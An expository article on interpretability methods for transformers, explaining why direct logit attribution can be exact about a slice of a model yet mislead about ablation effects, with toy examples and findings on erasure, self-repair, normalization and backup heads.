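# Attribution methods that are exact for part of a model but misleading about the whole

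## What an attribution measures, and in what sense it can be exact

An attribution is the amount of a neural network's output that a method assigns to one part of the network or its input. Suppose a language model gives "Mary" a higher score than "John" as the next word. An attribution method divides the difference between the scores among the words of the prompt or among the model's internal parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what computations a trained network performs, use attributions to decide which parts matter.

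Many attribution methods come with a proof, for instance that the shares add up to the output or that the reported slope is the true slope. The proof usually covers only a part or restricted version of the model, here called a slice, such as the last addition before the output, one layer, one path, or the model with some of its quantities frozen. A number that is correct about a slice can mislead when people read it as a prediction about the whole model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods for explaining single predictions, distinguishes attribution, which splits a prediction into contributions, from a causal effect, which is the change in the prediction when someone intervenes.

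### The transformer as a running sum

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and much of it uses the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by an MLP layer (a small feed-forward network), and each head and MLP layer reads the stream and adds a vector to it. A component can cancel an earlier addition only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

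Attention heads move information between positions. The QK ("query" and "key") part of a head determines how much the head takes from each position. It compares the stream at the current position with the stream at that position and each earlier one, and turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The OV ("output" and "value") part determines what the head copies, by multiplying the stream at each position by a fixed matrix. The head's output is the weighted sum of the results. This output is a linear function of the stream if the weights are held fixed, but in the real model the weights depend on the stream, which makes the output nonlinear. An MLP layer works on one position at a time and is also nonlinear.

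Before the output, a normalization step divides the final stream by a measure of its own size, σ. A last matrix, the unembedding, then produces one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the logits into probabilities. Bias terms aside,

logit of token t = (1/σ) × Σ (write of component c) · (output direction of t),

where the sum runs over every component and the embedding. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, point out the condition attached to this formula: the logits are linear in the writes only so long as σ keeps its value from the original run.

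Researchers often study the difference between two logits instead of a single one. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one, Mary and John go to a shop, John hands a drink to somebody, and the text breaks off where "Mary" should follow. The researchers subtracted the logit of "John" from that of "Mary". Over 100,000 examples, the average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. Subtracting cancels any shift that raises every logit equally, but it also removes whatever made the model produce a name at all, as Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) objected in *Summing Up The Facts*.

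### Changing a part and running the model again

An attribution divides up an output the model has already produced. To find out what the model would do without a component, researchers have to alter the component and rerun the model.

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, with an average, or with its value on another input, and each of these replacements can affect the result in its own way. Wang and colleagues avoided zero because later components may rely on the average value as a built-in constant. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the task depends on. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) compared the three replacements in a model built like GPT-2 small. They agreed to within seven percentage points in tests of which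 components a prediction needs, but the choice mattered a great deal in tests of which components can produce the prediction on their own.

Activation patching runs the model on one prompt with one activation taken from a different prompt, and measures how far the output moves. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, used pairs of prompts that match token for token except in chosen places. Each prompt lists sentences with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", and the model has to label a new sentence. Exchanging the two labels throughout reverses the right answer. When Gao and Gao took everything that attention reads at the label positions, in every layer, from the exchanged prompt, the patch reproduced the reversal exactly, at −7.18 nats (units of log-probability) in Qwen3-4B. They treated this only as a check on their code, since the prompts differ only at those positions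 and the result would therefore hold for any transformer. They learned more from a partial patch, in which the OV inputs at the label positions in nine upper layers reproduced 86% of the reversal.

Such experiments can measure two different things, and McGrath and colleagues borrow definitions from causal inference to keep them apart. The total effect of altering a component is the change in output when everything after it is free to respond. The direct effect is the change when all the other components keep their original values, so that the alteration reaches the output only through the component's own write to the final sum. For a component Z that changes to z′, other components M, input u and output Y:

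total effect = Y(u | Z = z′) − Y(u)

direct effect = Y(u | Z = z′, M = m(u)) − Y(u)

Here m(u) stands for the values the other components had on the original run. Ordinary ablation and activation patching measure total effects. A component's term in the logit formula is the negative of the direct effect of setting its write to zero with σ fixed.

A component's direct and total effects can differ completely. Only output written at the final token position reaches the logits directly, so a component at an earlier position has a direct effect of exactly zero, however much the prediction depends on it. Even at the final position, McGrath and colleagues found that early layers of a 7-billion-parameter model had large total effects but almost no direct effects.

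### A two-component example

Suppose a stream holds a single number that starts at 0. Component A adds 2. Component B reads the stream and adds −0.5 times its value, which is −1. The logit is the stream's final value, 2 − 1 = 1.

The contributions are +2 for A and −1 for B, and they sum exactly to the logit, which is 1. If A is removed, B receives an empty stream and writes nothing, so the logit is 0. Removing A lowers the logit by 1, although A contributed 2. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different effects. The contribution matches the direct effect, because removing A while holding B at −1 would lower the logit by 2, from 1 to −1. The removal gives the total effect, which includes the change in B's output from −1 to 0 that offsets half the loss.

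The effects of removing each component don't add up to the logit either. Removing A lowers it by 1 and removing B raises it by 1, so the effects sum to zero. In general, numbers that sum to the output differ from numbers that measure the effect of each removal, however carefully either set is computed. McGrath and colleagues use a toy model of the same form to show the extreme case, in which the second component writes exactly the negative of what the first writes. Removing the first then doesn't change the output, however large its contribution.

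The gap in real models can be about as large as in the example. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 largest contributors to a predicted token's logit, the logit fell by only 42 to 50% of the sum of their contributions. Oskin explains the shortfall as self-repair, in which later components change their output to offset the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) illustrates the arithmetic with an attention head whose direct effect is 0.5 logits. If ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is about 0.3.

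Removing components also changes the normalization. The stream shrinks, so σ falls and all the logits grow together. When Oskin used raw logits on the released GPT-2, this effect made the ratio of measured to predicted loss negative, so Oskin measures damage by the target's lead over its closest rival.

A's contribution of 2 correctly measures how much A added to the final sum, given what B did. Deleting A, editing it or predicting the model's behaviour on a changed input raises a wider question, which is what would happen if A were different. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), for example, ranks attention heads by how far they write towards one answer over another, but does not assume that these scores add up to the effect of an intervention, and tests the heads separately by ablation and patching.

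### Kinds of exactness

A small change to the example separates the kinds of exactness that attribution methods offer. Suppose B writes −x²/4, where x is what it reads. The original run is unchanged, since B reads 2 and still writes −1. But if A writes 1 instead of 2, B writes −0.25 and the logit falls by 0.25 to 0.75. Here is what each kind of number would lead someone to expect.

| Kind of exactness | What stays fixed | Expected fall in the logit |
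| --- | --- | --- |
| A sum that equals the output | Every other write, and σ | 1 |
| A linear map correct for one prompt | Attention weights and other multipliers that depend on the input | 0.5 |
| A derivative | The slope at the original point | 0 |
| A total conserved within each layer | The original activations, and the amount each layer hands back | 0.5, if credit scales with the write |
| A measurement of one path | Every other path | 1 |
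| Rerunning the whole model | Nothing after A | 0.25 |

A correct sum is the easiest kind of exactness to obtain. Gao and Gao report that the contributions of all heads and MLP layers summed to within 0.05 nats of the model's own logit on every prompt. But a correct total does not determine the individual contributions. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a function that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the slope between a reference input and the actual one, splits the output evenly between the two inputs if the reference is (0, 0). If the reference is (1, 0), it gives all the credit to the second input. In both cases, the contributions sum to the change in output from the reference.

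An attribution that sums exactly to the output can also credit something that has no effect. *READ* (2026) describes a decomposition for a video model that projects each contribution onto the classifier's weights and reproduces the logit exactly. The normalization before the classifier discards the length of the stream vector, so a token that changes only that length does not affect the logit, but the decomposition still gives it credit. The part of the projection direction that produces this credit made up 32 to 44% of the direction.

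B can be treated as multiplying its input by a factor that itself depends on the input. The factor was −0.5 on the original run, and freezing it at that value gives the linear map. Attention heads have the same form, since they multiply a linear function of the stream by weights that also depend on the stream. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) freeze the attention weights and normalization factors for a single prompt and replace the MLP layers with trained substitutes plus a correction for their errors. The resulting model matches the original model's outputs on that prompt exactly, but they warn that it may still use different mechanisms. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away.

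The derivative in the table is zero because, at A = 2, B's response cancels the effect of a tiny increase in A's write. This holds only for tiny changes, so the derivative can't predict the effect of halving the write. Real components make much larger changes. *READ* found that the median block moved the stream by 23.8% of its length, and the first block by 97%. An ordinary derivative also combines direct and indirect influence, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes, so isolating direct effects requires a different calculation.

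Conservation rules assign credit backwards from the output. The best known, layer-wise relevance propagation, does this so that the credit entering each layer equals the credit leaving it. In the example, B's −1 is passed back to A, its only input, which leaves A with 2 − 1 = 1. When a component has several inputs, the rule's designer chooses how to divide the credit among them, and conservation alone cannot show that one division is better than another.

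Measuring a path involves no approximation. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives each path through the network its own copy of the input, so that one copy can be changed without changing the others. Sending A's new write only to the final sum lowers the logit by 1, and sending it only to B raises the logit by 0.75. These effects add up to the true change of −0.25 because the paths meet only in an addition. Effects are not guaranteed to add up when paths meet inside a nonlinear component. The measurement also depends on the substitute input, and a different one gives a different, equally genuine result.

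### Three meanings of "completeness"

The word "completeness" often appears as a recommendation for an attribution method or a circuit, and it has three unrelated senses.

In work on feature attribution, "exact" refers to the summation property, which means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the prediction at the reference point. This property is proved for a method, so we know it holds before examining a particular model. The +2 and −1 in the example have this property.

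A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a behaviour. Whether it is complete is tested by experiment. Wang and colleagues call a circuit C complete if it performs similarly to the full model M under every further ablation. For any set K of components from the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small, where F is the average logit difference. They imagine a model that runs two identical sub-circuits in parallel and succeeds if either one does. One sub-circuit alone reproduces the behaviour, so it looks like a full explanation. But ablating it leaves nothing in the supposed circuit, while the full model still succeeds by using the other sub-circuit.

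The completeness score applies to attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another in a frozen model of the kind Ameisen and colleagues build. The trained substitutes for the MLP layers never reproduce those layers perfectly, so the graph includes "error nodes" for what they miss. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the score as the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or token embeddings rather than error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. Ameisen and colleagues give an example graph with a score of 0.80.

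The summation property holds even when the score is low, because the error nodes count towards the sum. Ameisen and colleagues tried their method on a malware request with scrambled spelling, which the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The inputs to each feature still added up exactly, but the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

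## Splitting the output among the components that wrote it

Direct logit attribution (DLA) divides a logit, or the difference between two logits, among the components whose outputs add up to the final residual stream. Part of its appeal is that it needs only one ordinary run of the model, whereas ablation and patching need another run for each component.

### Deriving the formula

The formula for a single logit given earlier extends to the difference between two. Write the final residual stream x as the embedding e plus the write z_c of each component c:

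x = e + Σ z_c

To compare two tokens y and y′, subtract the output direction of y′ from that of y and call the result w. (The final normalization also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which w absorbs. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, subtracts the average of the coordinates as well, but that step is linear, so researchers usually fold it into the neighbouring weights.) Biases aside,

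logit(y) − logit(y′) = (w · x)/σ = (w · e)/σ + Σ (w · z_c)/σ

The term (w · z_c)/σ is the DLA of component c. If it is positive, the component's write favours y over y′.

Gao and Gao prove this as a proposition and describe it as an identity. It holds for any network that reads its output linearly from a sum divided by one common factor. The proof uses only the fact that a dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so it also applies to a transformer with random weights that can't do any task. A match between the summed contributions and the model's logit is therefore not evidence for any theory of how the model works.

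A mismatch would reveal a programming error, such as a forgotten component, and Gao and Gao use the identity to check for such errors. Rounding probably explains much of the small mismatch they report, since the models ran in a 16-bit number format. They run a separate experiment to test whether the heads they name can do the task by themselves.

The sum can also be divided more finely, because an attention head's output is itself a weighted sum over the positions it reads from. Chughtai and colleagues therefore split each head's DLA by source token. For prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", they called a head a "subject head" if the subject's tokens contributed more than ten times as much to its DLA as the words stating the relation. This split is also exact, but they warn that it may mislead on longer prompts, where the model can move information to intermediate tokens before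 the head reads it.

The number of components that explain a prediction depends on how the total is defined, even when the contributions sum exactly to the logit. Oskin split the logit among individual MLP units and attention channels, ranked them by contribution, and counted how many it took to reach 90% of the total. In a model built like GPT-2 small, the median count was 53 for the net sum, 11,974 for the sum of positive contributions, and 23,971 for the sum of absolute values. The counts differ so much because most contributions cancel. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token totaled a median of seven times the net sum.

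### Credit goes to the last writer

A component can supply the answer while writing little of it directly to the logits. Suppose component A writes the answer in a direction that the unembedding ignores, and component B reads it and writes the same answer in a direction that the unembedding reads. Direct logit attribution (DLA) gives B all the credit, even though removing A would also remove the answer.

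Gao and Gao found an arrangement close to this in Qwen3-4B, when the model labels a new sentence after twelve labelled examples. "Reader" heads in layers 21 to 29 find the earlier sentences of the same class and bring their labels to the final position. "Copier" heads in the last six layers then turn that information into logits. The model's preference for the right label over the other one averaged 0.68 nats. Replacing the new sentence with one of the other class lowered this number by 1.33 nats. The direct accounting divides both figures as follows, with the last component row obtained by subtraction.

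| Components | Share of the original preference (nats) | Share of the change (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention, layers 30–35 (copiers) | +0.66 | −1.12 |
| Attention, layers 21–29 (readers) | +0.14 | −0.36 |
| Late MLP layers | −0.11 | +0.25 |
| Everything else | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Total | +0.68 | −1.33 |

Going by the table, the readers look like minor contributors, with 27% of the change. But when Gao and Gao took the attention outputs of layers 21 to 29 from the altered prompt and patched them into the original run, the preference fell by 1.10 nats, or 83% of the change. The patch includes everything that later layers do with the readers' output, while DLA includes only what the readers wrote to the logits themselves. As Gao and Gao put it, the direct accounting credits each nat to the last component that wrote it, and patching credits it to its source. (Their later experiments, which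 cut individual connections, show that the copiers are only one of several routes from the readers to the output.)

Gao and Gao also tested whether DLA could predict the effect of removing heads. Based on the contributions, they expected ablating the seven heads with the largest direct effects in the copier layers to remove 0.3 to 0.5 nats of the original 0.68. The measured loss was 0.16 nats, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.56 to a gain of 0.24. They count this as weak support. The result is also compatible with no effect, so it gives little reason to trust DLA to predict the effects of ablation, even for heads near the output.

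### Output that later components erase

DLA can also give a component a large score for output that later components cancel. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model. In this process, which they call erasure, one component writes a vector to the residual stream, other components use it, and a later component reads it and writes its negative.

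To track how much of a vector b survives in another vector a, they define the projection ratio

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

The ratio is 1 if a contains all of b, 0 if it contains none, and negative if a points against b. Janiak and colleagues set b to the output of L0H2, an attention head in the first layer, and a to the residual stream at successive points in the network. Over 300 samples of training text, the median ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output and stayed there through the second layer. It then dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads.

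Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the direction opposite to L0H2's output, and together they removed a median of about 91% of it. To test whether these heads were responding to L0H2 or would have written in that direction anyway, the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from what the heads copy but left it in place for the rest of the model. With this change, the ratio after the third layer's attention stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on the heads reading what L0H2 wrote.

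The erasure shows up in DLA as two large contributions of opposite sign. Janiak and colleagues compared L0H2's contribution with the part of the erasing heads' contribution that came from reading L0H2's output, using the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 samples. The correlation was −0.70. For each logit that DLA attributed to L0H2, the erasing heads subtracted about 0.61 on average.

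They then looked for prompts on which this would mislead someone using DLA. They picked four tokens whose unembedding directions line up with L0H2's output and wrote a prompt to elicit each one. In one prompt, something is in the cupboard "either on the top or on the", and the model correctly predicts "bottom". DLA shows L0H2 favouring "bottom" over "top", which suggests that the head used the prompt to find the answer. But when they fed L0H2 unrelated text, its contribution hardly changed, while the same replacement greatly changed the contributions of four other heads that scored highly on these prompts. L0H2 produces much the same output whatever the prompt, and that output happens to point towards "bottom".

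The arithmetic is correct. L0H2 did write that vector, and the erasing heads' negative terms appear elsewhere in the same sum. Adding the writer and its erasers together would give the small net contribution, but a researcher would first have to know which heads belong together, which DLA doesn't show. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, which cancels a constant push towards one token, and using activation patching as well. Averaging wouldn't help with Gao and Gao's readers, whose output changes with the prompt but reaches the logits through other heads.

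It is hard to say how common the problem is, because the study covers one head in one small model and the researchers chose the four prompts to produce misleading scores.

### Attribution and patching in two reward models

Reward models score a response to a prompt and supply the training signal when developers train language models on human preferences. A reward model ends in a single output direction instead of one for each token in the vocabulary, so the same derivation splits its score among its components. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) made a broader comparison between this split and activation patching, using two reward models with 8 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM.

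The attributions pointed to the end of the network. For helpfulness, safety and correctness, Nadaf split the scores on 200 pairs of responses, each with a preferred and a rejected response. In both models, the last MLP layer was among the ten largest contributors on at least 192 of the 200 pairs. For the patching, Nadaf replaced each of the 64 attention and MLP layers' outputs on the preferred response with its output on the rejected one, and measured the change in the score. If attribution predicted these effects, ranking the layers by either measure would give a similar order and a correlation near 1. The rank correlations were:

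| Type of preference | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the helpfulness example in Skywork-Reward, the last three MLP layers had the largest attributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 units of reward, but patching them had almost no effect. The largest patching effects came from the first two MLP layers, at 30.31 and 11.53, and the first attention layer, at 6.09.

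The correlations in the table come from only three examples in two models. Patching all 64 layers took about 30 minutes for each pair, compared with about 10 seconds for attribution, and Nadaf patched only one pair for each type of preference. Six values between −0.45 and +0.13 can't establish that the correlation is negative in general, but they do make a strong positive relationship look unlikely.

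Part of the disagreement also comes from the comparison itself, because the attribution counts what a layer writes at the final position, while the patch replaces the layer's output at every position. Early layers process the whole text and every later layer depends on them, so they would have large patching effects in almost any transformer.

Nadaf explains the weak effects of late MLP layers by redundancy, with parallel paths compensating for the change. This can't be the full explanation for the last MLP layer, because only the final normalization comes after it, so no other component can compensate. The layer may write a similar amount for both responses. It would then contribute a lot to the score, but swapping one output for the other would change little.

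### The normalization factor

DLA keeps σ at its value from the original run, but removing a write changes σ even if every other component stays fixed. If the new value is σ′, removing the write z lowers the logit by

(w · x)/σ − (w · (x − z))/σ′ = (w · z)/σ + (w · (x − z)) × (1/σ − 1/σ′)

where w is now the direction for a single token. The first term on the right is the DLA. The second is the contribution of everything else, multiplied by the change in scale, and it can be large even when σ barely moves. Suppose a logit is 15 and a head's DLA is 0.3. Removing the head leaves 14.7 at the old scale. If σ also falls by 1%, the 14.7 grows to about 14.85, so the logit drops by only 0.15, half of what DLA predicts.

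Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error by building versions of GPT-2 in which σ is fixed. They replaced σ with a constant close to its average, one normalization step at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement so that it could adapt. The modified models predict text almost as well as the originals. On one filtered test set, the modified GPT-2 Small's loss was 0.09 nats per token higher than the original's.

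They then computed, for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, both the DLA and the drop in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream and let σ respond. They call this drop the direct effect. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average gap between the two numbers, as a percentage of the average size of the direct effect, was:

- 49% in the original model (95% interval 30 to 66%)
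- 58% in a control model with the same amount of extra training but normal LayerNorm (39 to 75%)
- 0% in the model without LayerNorm.

The zero follows from the algebra, since the second term vanishes when σ is constant. The 49% is more informative because it shows that DLA in an ordinary GPT-2 can miss the direct effect by about half, even before counting any changes in later components. That figure is for single logits. The error term grows with the size of what remains after the removal, so it may be smaller for the logit differences that many studies use. Even without LayerNorm, DLA doesn't measure total effects, since the attention and MLP layers still respond to changes in their inputs.

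Some neurons affect the output almost entirely through σ, and DLA misses them. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the last MLP layer. These have unusually large output weights but write in directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero, so they hardly affect any logit directly. Instead, they lengthen the final stream, which raises σ and shrinks all the logits together. This makes the model less confident but seldom changes its top prediction.

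To measure this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once with σ free to change and once with σ held at its original value. They compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 random neurons from the same layer. Holding σ fixed made no significant difference to the change in the model's loss for the random neurons, but it made a large difference for the entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect. They also found entropy neurons in models from several other families, including LLaMA2 7B. Assuming a fixed σ is therefore safe for most single neurons in that layer, at least when the measure is loss, but not for a few important ones.

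The models without LayerNorm provide an independent check. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium and in the version without LayerNorm. Replacing the neurons' activations with averages raised the loss in the original but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident, which would be expected if they had lost a mechanism for lowering confidence, though Baroni and colleagues suspect other causes too. The extra training alone also weakened the neurons' effect, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the role of LayerNorm.

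### Finding writers and measuring importance

A defender of DLA can accept these results and reply that the method shows which components wrote the answer, and misleads only when people treat it as a ranking of importance. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that, for some questions, patching is more misleading. The study uses prompts whose examples contradict one another. Some heads encode the conflict and others settle it, and the goal was to find the heads that settle it. Patching clean activations into the heads that encode the conflict would remove the conflict, so those heads would wrongly appear to settle it. DLA avoids this error because it measures what each head contributed given the evidence it actually received.

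This seems right, and the exact sum is useful here. Gao and Gao found that no head in Qwen3-4B directly wrote more than 0.2 nats of the answer. So if heads alone write a preference of 1.3 nats, at least seven must contribute, and a search for one head that writes the answer would fail. This holds regardless of how the model would respond to an intervention. But erasure limits the reply, because a list of components that wrote "bottom" would include L0H2 even though other heads removed most of its output.

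Large contributions are some evidence of importance. When Oskin removed the 128 largest contributors to a prediction, the model's top token changed in nearly every case, while removing the same number of random components changed it in at most 5% of cases. But DLA was a poor way to choose circuits in *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which examined a transformer that produces mathematical formulas to fit data. Its circuits were larger than those found by patching and contained many unnecessary components. DLA also provided no principled cutoff for how many components to include.

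*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) separates contribution from importance most directly. The models were asked questions about a statement planted in a long text. The researchers scored each attention head by how much it contributed to the answer's logit when reading from the planted statement, compared with reading from the rest of the text. On most models, ablating the top-scoring heads damaged the answers more than ablating heads chosen by their attention patterns alone.

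Removing a head that writes towards the answer is bound to lower the answer's logit, which could make this result circular. To test this, the researchers ablated the heads at the bottom of the ranking, which also contributed strongly to the correct answer but mostly from unrelated parts of the text. Answer quality stayed close to normal, about the same as after ablating random heads.

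## What happens when later components compensate for a removed one

Self-repair makes the removal of a component less damaging than its contribution suggests. Its size is the gap between the component's two effects:

self-repair = total effect − direct effect

Suppose component A adds 2 to the logit and a later component B adds max(0, 1 − a), where a is A's output. On the original run, B adds 0 and the logit is 2. Removing A while holding B at 0 lowers the logit by 2, so the direct effect is −2. If B is recomputed, it adds 1 and the logit falls only to 1. The total effect is therefore −1, and the self-repair is the difference between the two effects, 1.

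Measuring the gap between a layer's direct and total effects requires both measurements on the same input. In a transformer that fills in missing labels in a table, for example, researchers can replace one layer's output twice, once letting the later layers recompute their outputs and once holding those outputs at their original values. A prediction that gets worse after an ablation and recovers over the following layers isn't enough to show compensation, since those layers might have produced the same outputs without the ablation.

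### Repair, erasure and redundancy

The table shows three arrangements that can make an ablation look harmless. The backup is the B just described, and the eraser writes −0.5 times A's output. In the redundant case, A writes in a direction that the unembedding ignores, and a later component writes 1 if either A's signal or a duplicate from elsewhere is present.

| Arrangement | Later component's write, before and after removing A | Logit, before and after | Direct effect | Total effect |
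| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backup | 0, then 1 | 2, then 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Erasure | −1, then 0 | 1, then 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Redundancy | 1, then 1 | 1, then 1 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing the two effects separates redundancy from backups and erasers, but it doesn't distinguish a backup from an eraser. To do that, a researcher has to check what the later component wrote on the original run, when an eraser was already subtracting and a backup wrote nothing. Much of the literature calls both "self-repair".

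### The Hydra effect and its noisier successor

McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a given player plays. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's original top token. They expected the logit to fall by at least the layer's direct contribution, since the ablation might also disrupt later layers that used the layer's output, but for most layers and prompts it fell by less.

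In the examples plotted in "The Hydra Effect", attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer's logit after an earlier attention layer was ablated, while the other attention layers hardly changed. MLP layers that had been lowering the top token's logit also lowered it less. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The relationship between direct effect and compensation was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLP layers lowering the logit less, and very little came from attention layers contributing more.

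Wang and colleagues saw similar compensation in GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout caused it. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which favours networks with backup components. But DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without dropout and it still compensates, so dropout can't be necessary.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* studied single attention heads on ordinary text, whereas earlier work had studied whole layers on factual prompts. The researchers replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using up to a million tokens per model. To avoid measuring noise, they focused on the 2% of tokens where the head being tested had its largest direct effect.

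Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token for the same head. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect barely predicted the change in the logit. Multiplying every DLA contribution by a fixed factor, such as 0.3, would therefore not reliably predict the effect of ablation.

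### Backup heads and suppression heads

Backup heads are the best-documented mechanism of compensation. In the name-completion task, three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output, and Wang and colleagues found eight others that do more of this when the three are missing. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that ablating the three name movers lowered the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

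Ablating the name movers again while holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the lead by a further 0.57 logits, which confirms that the backups were doing some of the repair. That drop is only about half of the 1.11 logits the backups had added, so other parts of the model presumably compensated when the backups were held fixed.

Backup heads are hard to spot in an intact model. The best attribution score computed without ablation ranked a backup head above an ordinary one only 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their ablation effect grew after the name movers were removed, which raised the figure to 94%. Holding the normalization factors fixed raised it to 98%, so the backups' response isn't a by-product of rescaling.

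Other heads repair the output by doing less. A copy-suppression head attends back to a word in the prompt that the model is about to repeat, and lowers that word's logit. If earlier heads stop promoting the word, the head has less to suppress. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated this release from other kinds of repair on the name task:

fall in the output = D − R − B − N

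Here D is the direct contribution lost from the ablated heads, R is the reduction in suppression, B is the net change in all other components' contributions, and N is the effect of the new normalization factor. This is an identity, like DLA, but its terms come from comparing two real runs, so they describe how the model responded to the ablation. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten heads that contributed most to the right name produced 0.97 logits of repair. Reduced suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and other components for 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for normalization.

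The amount of repair depended heavily on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models trained on the same data, using ablations that each removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model made up slightly more than the full 0.5 logits, while the 12-billion-parameter model made up only about 0.12. Without ablation, suppression heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the small model and 0.2 in the large one, so the large model had much less suppression to remove. On this task, DLA predicted the effects of ablation far better in the large model than in the small one.

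### Erasing neurons and the normalization factor

Single MLP neurons can also erase, much like the erasing heads in GELU-4L. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found neurons in the last MLP layer that lower the correct token's logit on the original run and lower it less after an ablation. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. Llama-7B's last MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, yet on over 40% of the tokens studied, the strongest repairing neuron alone offset at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect.

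However, the neurons responsible for the repair changed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of tokens. A researcher therefore can't make one list of the neurons that erase a head's output and subtract their effects from the head's contribution on every prompt.

The fall in σ after a removal also counts as repair, even though no component responds. Components tend to write in similar directions, so removing one usually shortens the final stream. In Pythia-160M, attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so the last-layer heads are followed only by the final normalization, and its effect can be measured in isolation. When the researchers replaced one of these heads' output with output from other text, σ fell on 91% of tokens. It fell on 99% when they used an average and on every token when they used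 zero. Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing to it.

The study's figure of about 30% for normalization's contribution to self-repair is a share of the head's direct effect, although it is often cited as a share of the repair itself. The researchers capped the share for each token between 0 and 100% because the uncapped averages were too extreme to interpret. They treat the result as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

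### Redistribution inside attention

One kind of compensation happens within a single attention head. The head uses the softmax function to turn its scores into weights that sum to 1, so lowering one weight raises the others. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions that hold the values 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Removing either of the first two scores alone moves its weight to the other position, and the output is still 1. Removing both moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

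Gradients miss the two scores for the same reason. Let s_j be the weight on position j, and g_j the slope of the output z with respect to that weight. The slope with respect to the score a_j is

∂z/∂a_j = s_j × Σ s_k (g_j − g_k)

where the sum runs over the other positions k. For the first score, the second position's term is zero because g is the same at both positions, and the third position's term is zero because its weight is zero. The gradient therefore vanishes, although the head's output depends entirely on these two positions. An ablation and a gradient that both come out at zero might seem to confirm each other, but here they share a blind spot, since each tests one score at a time.

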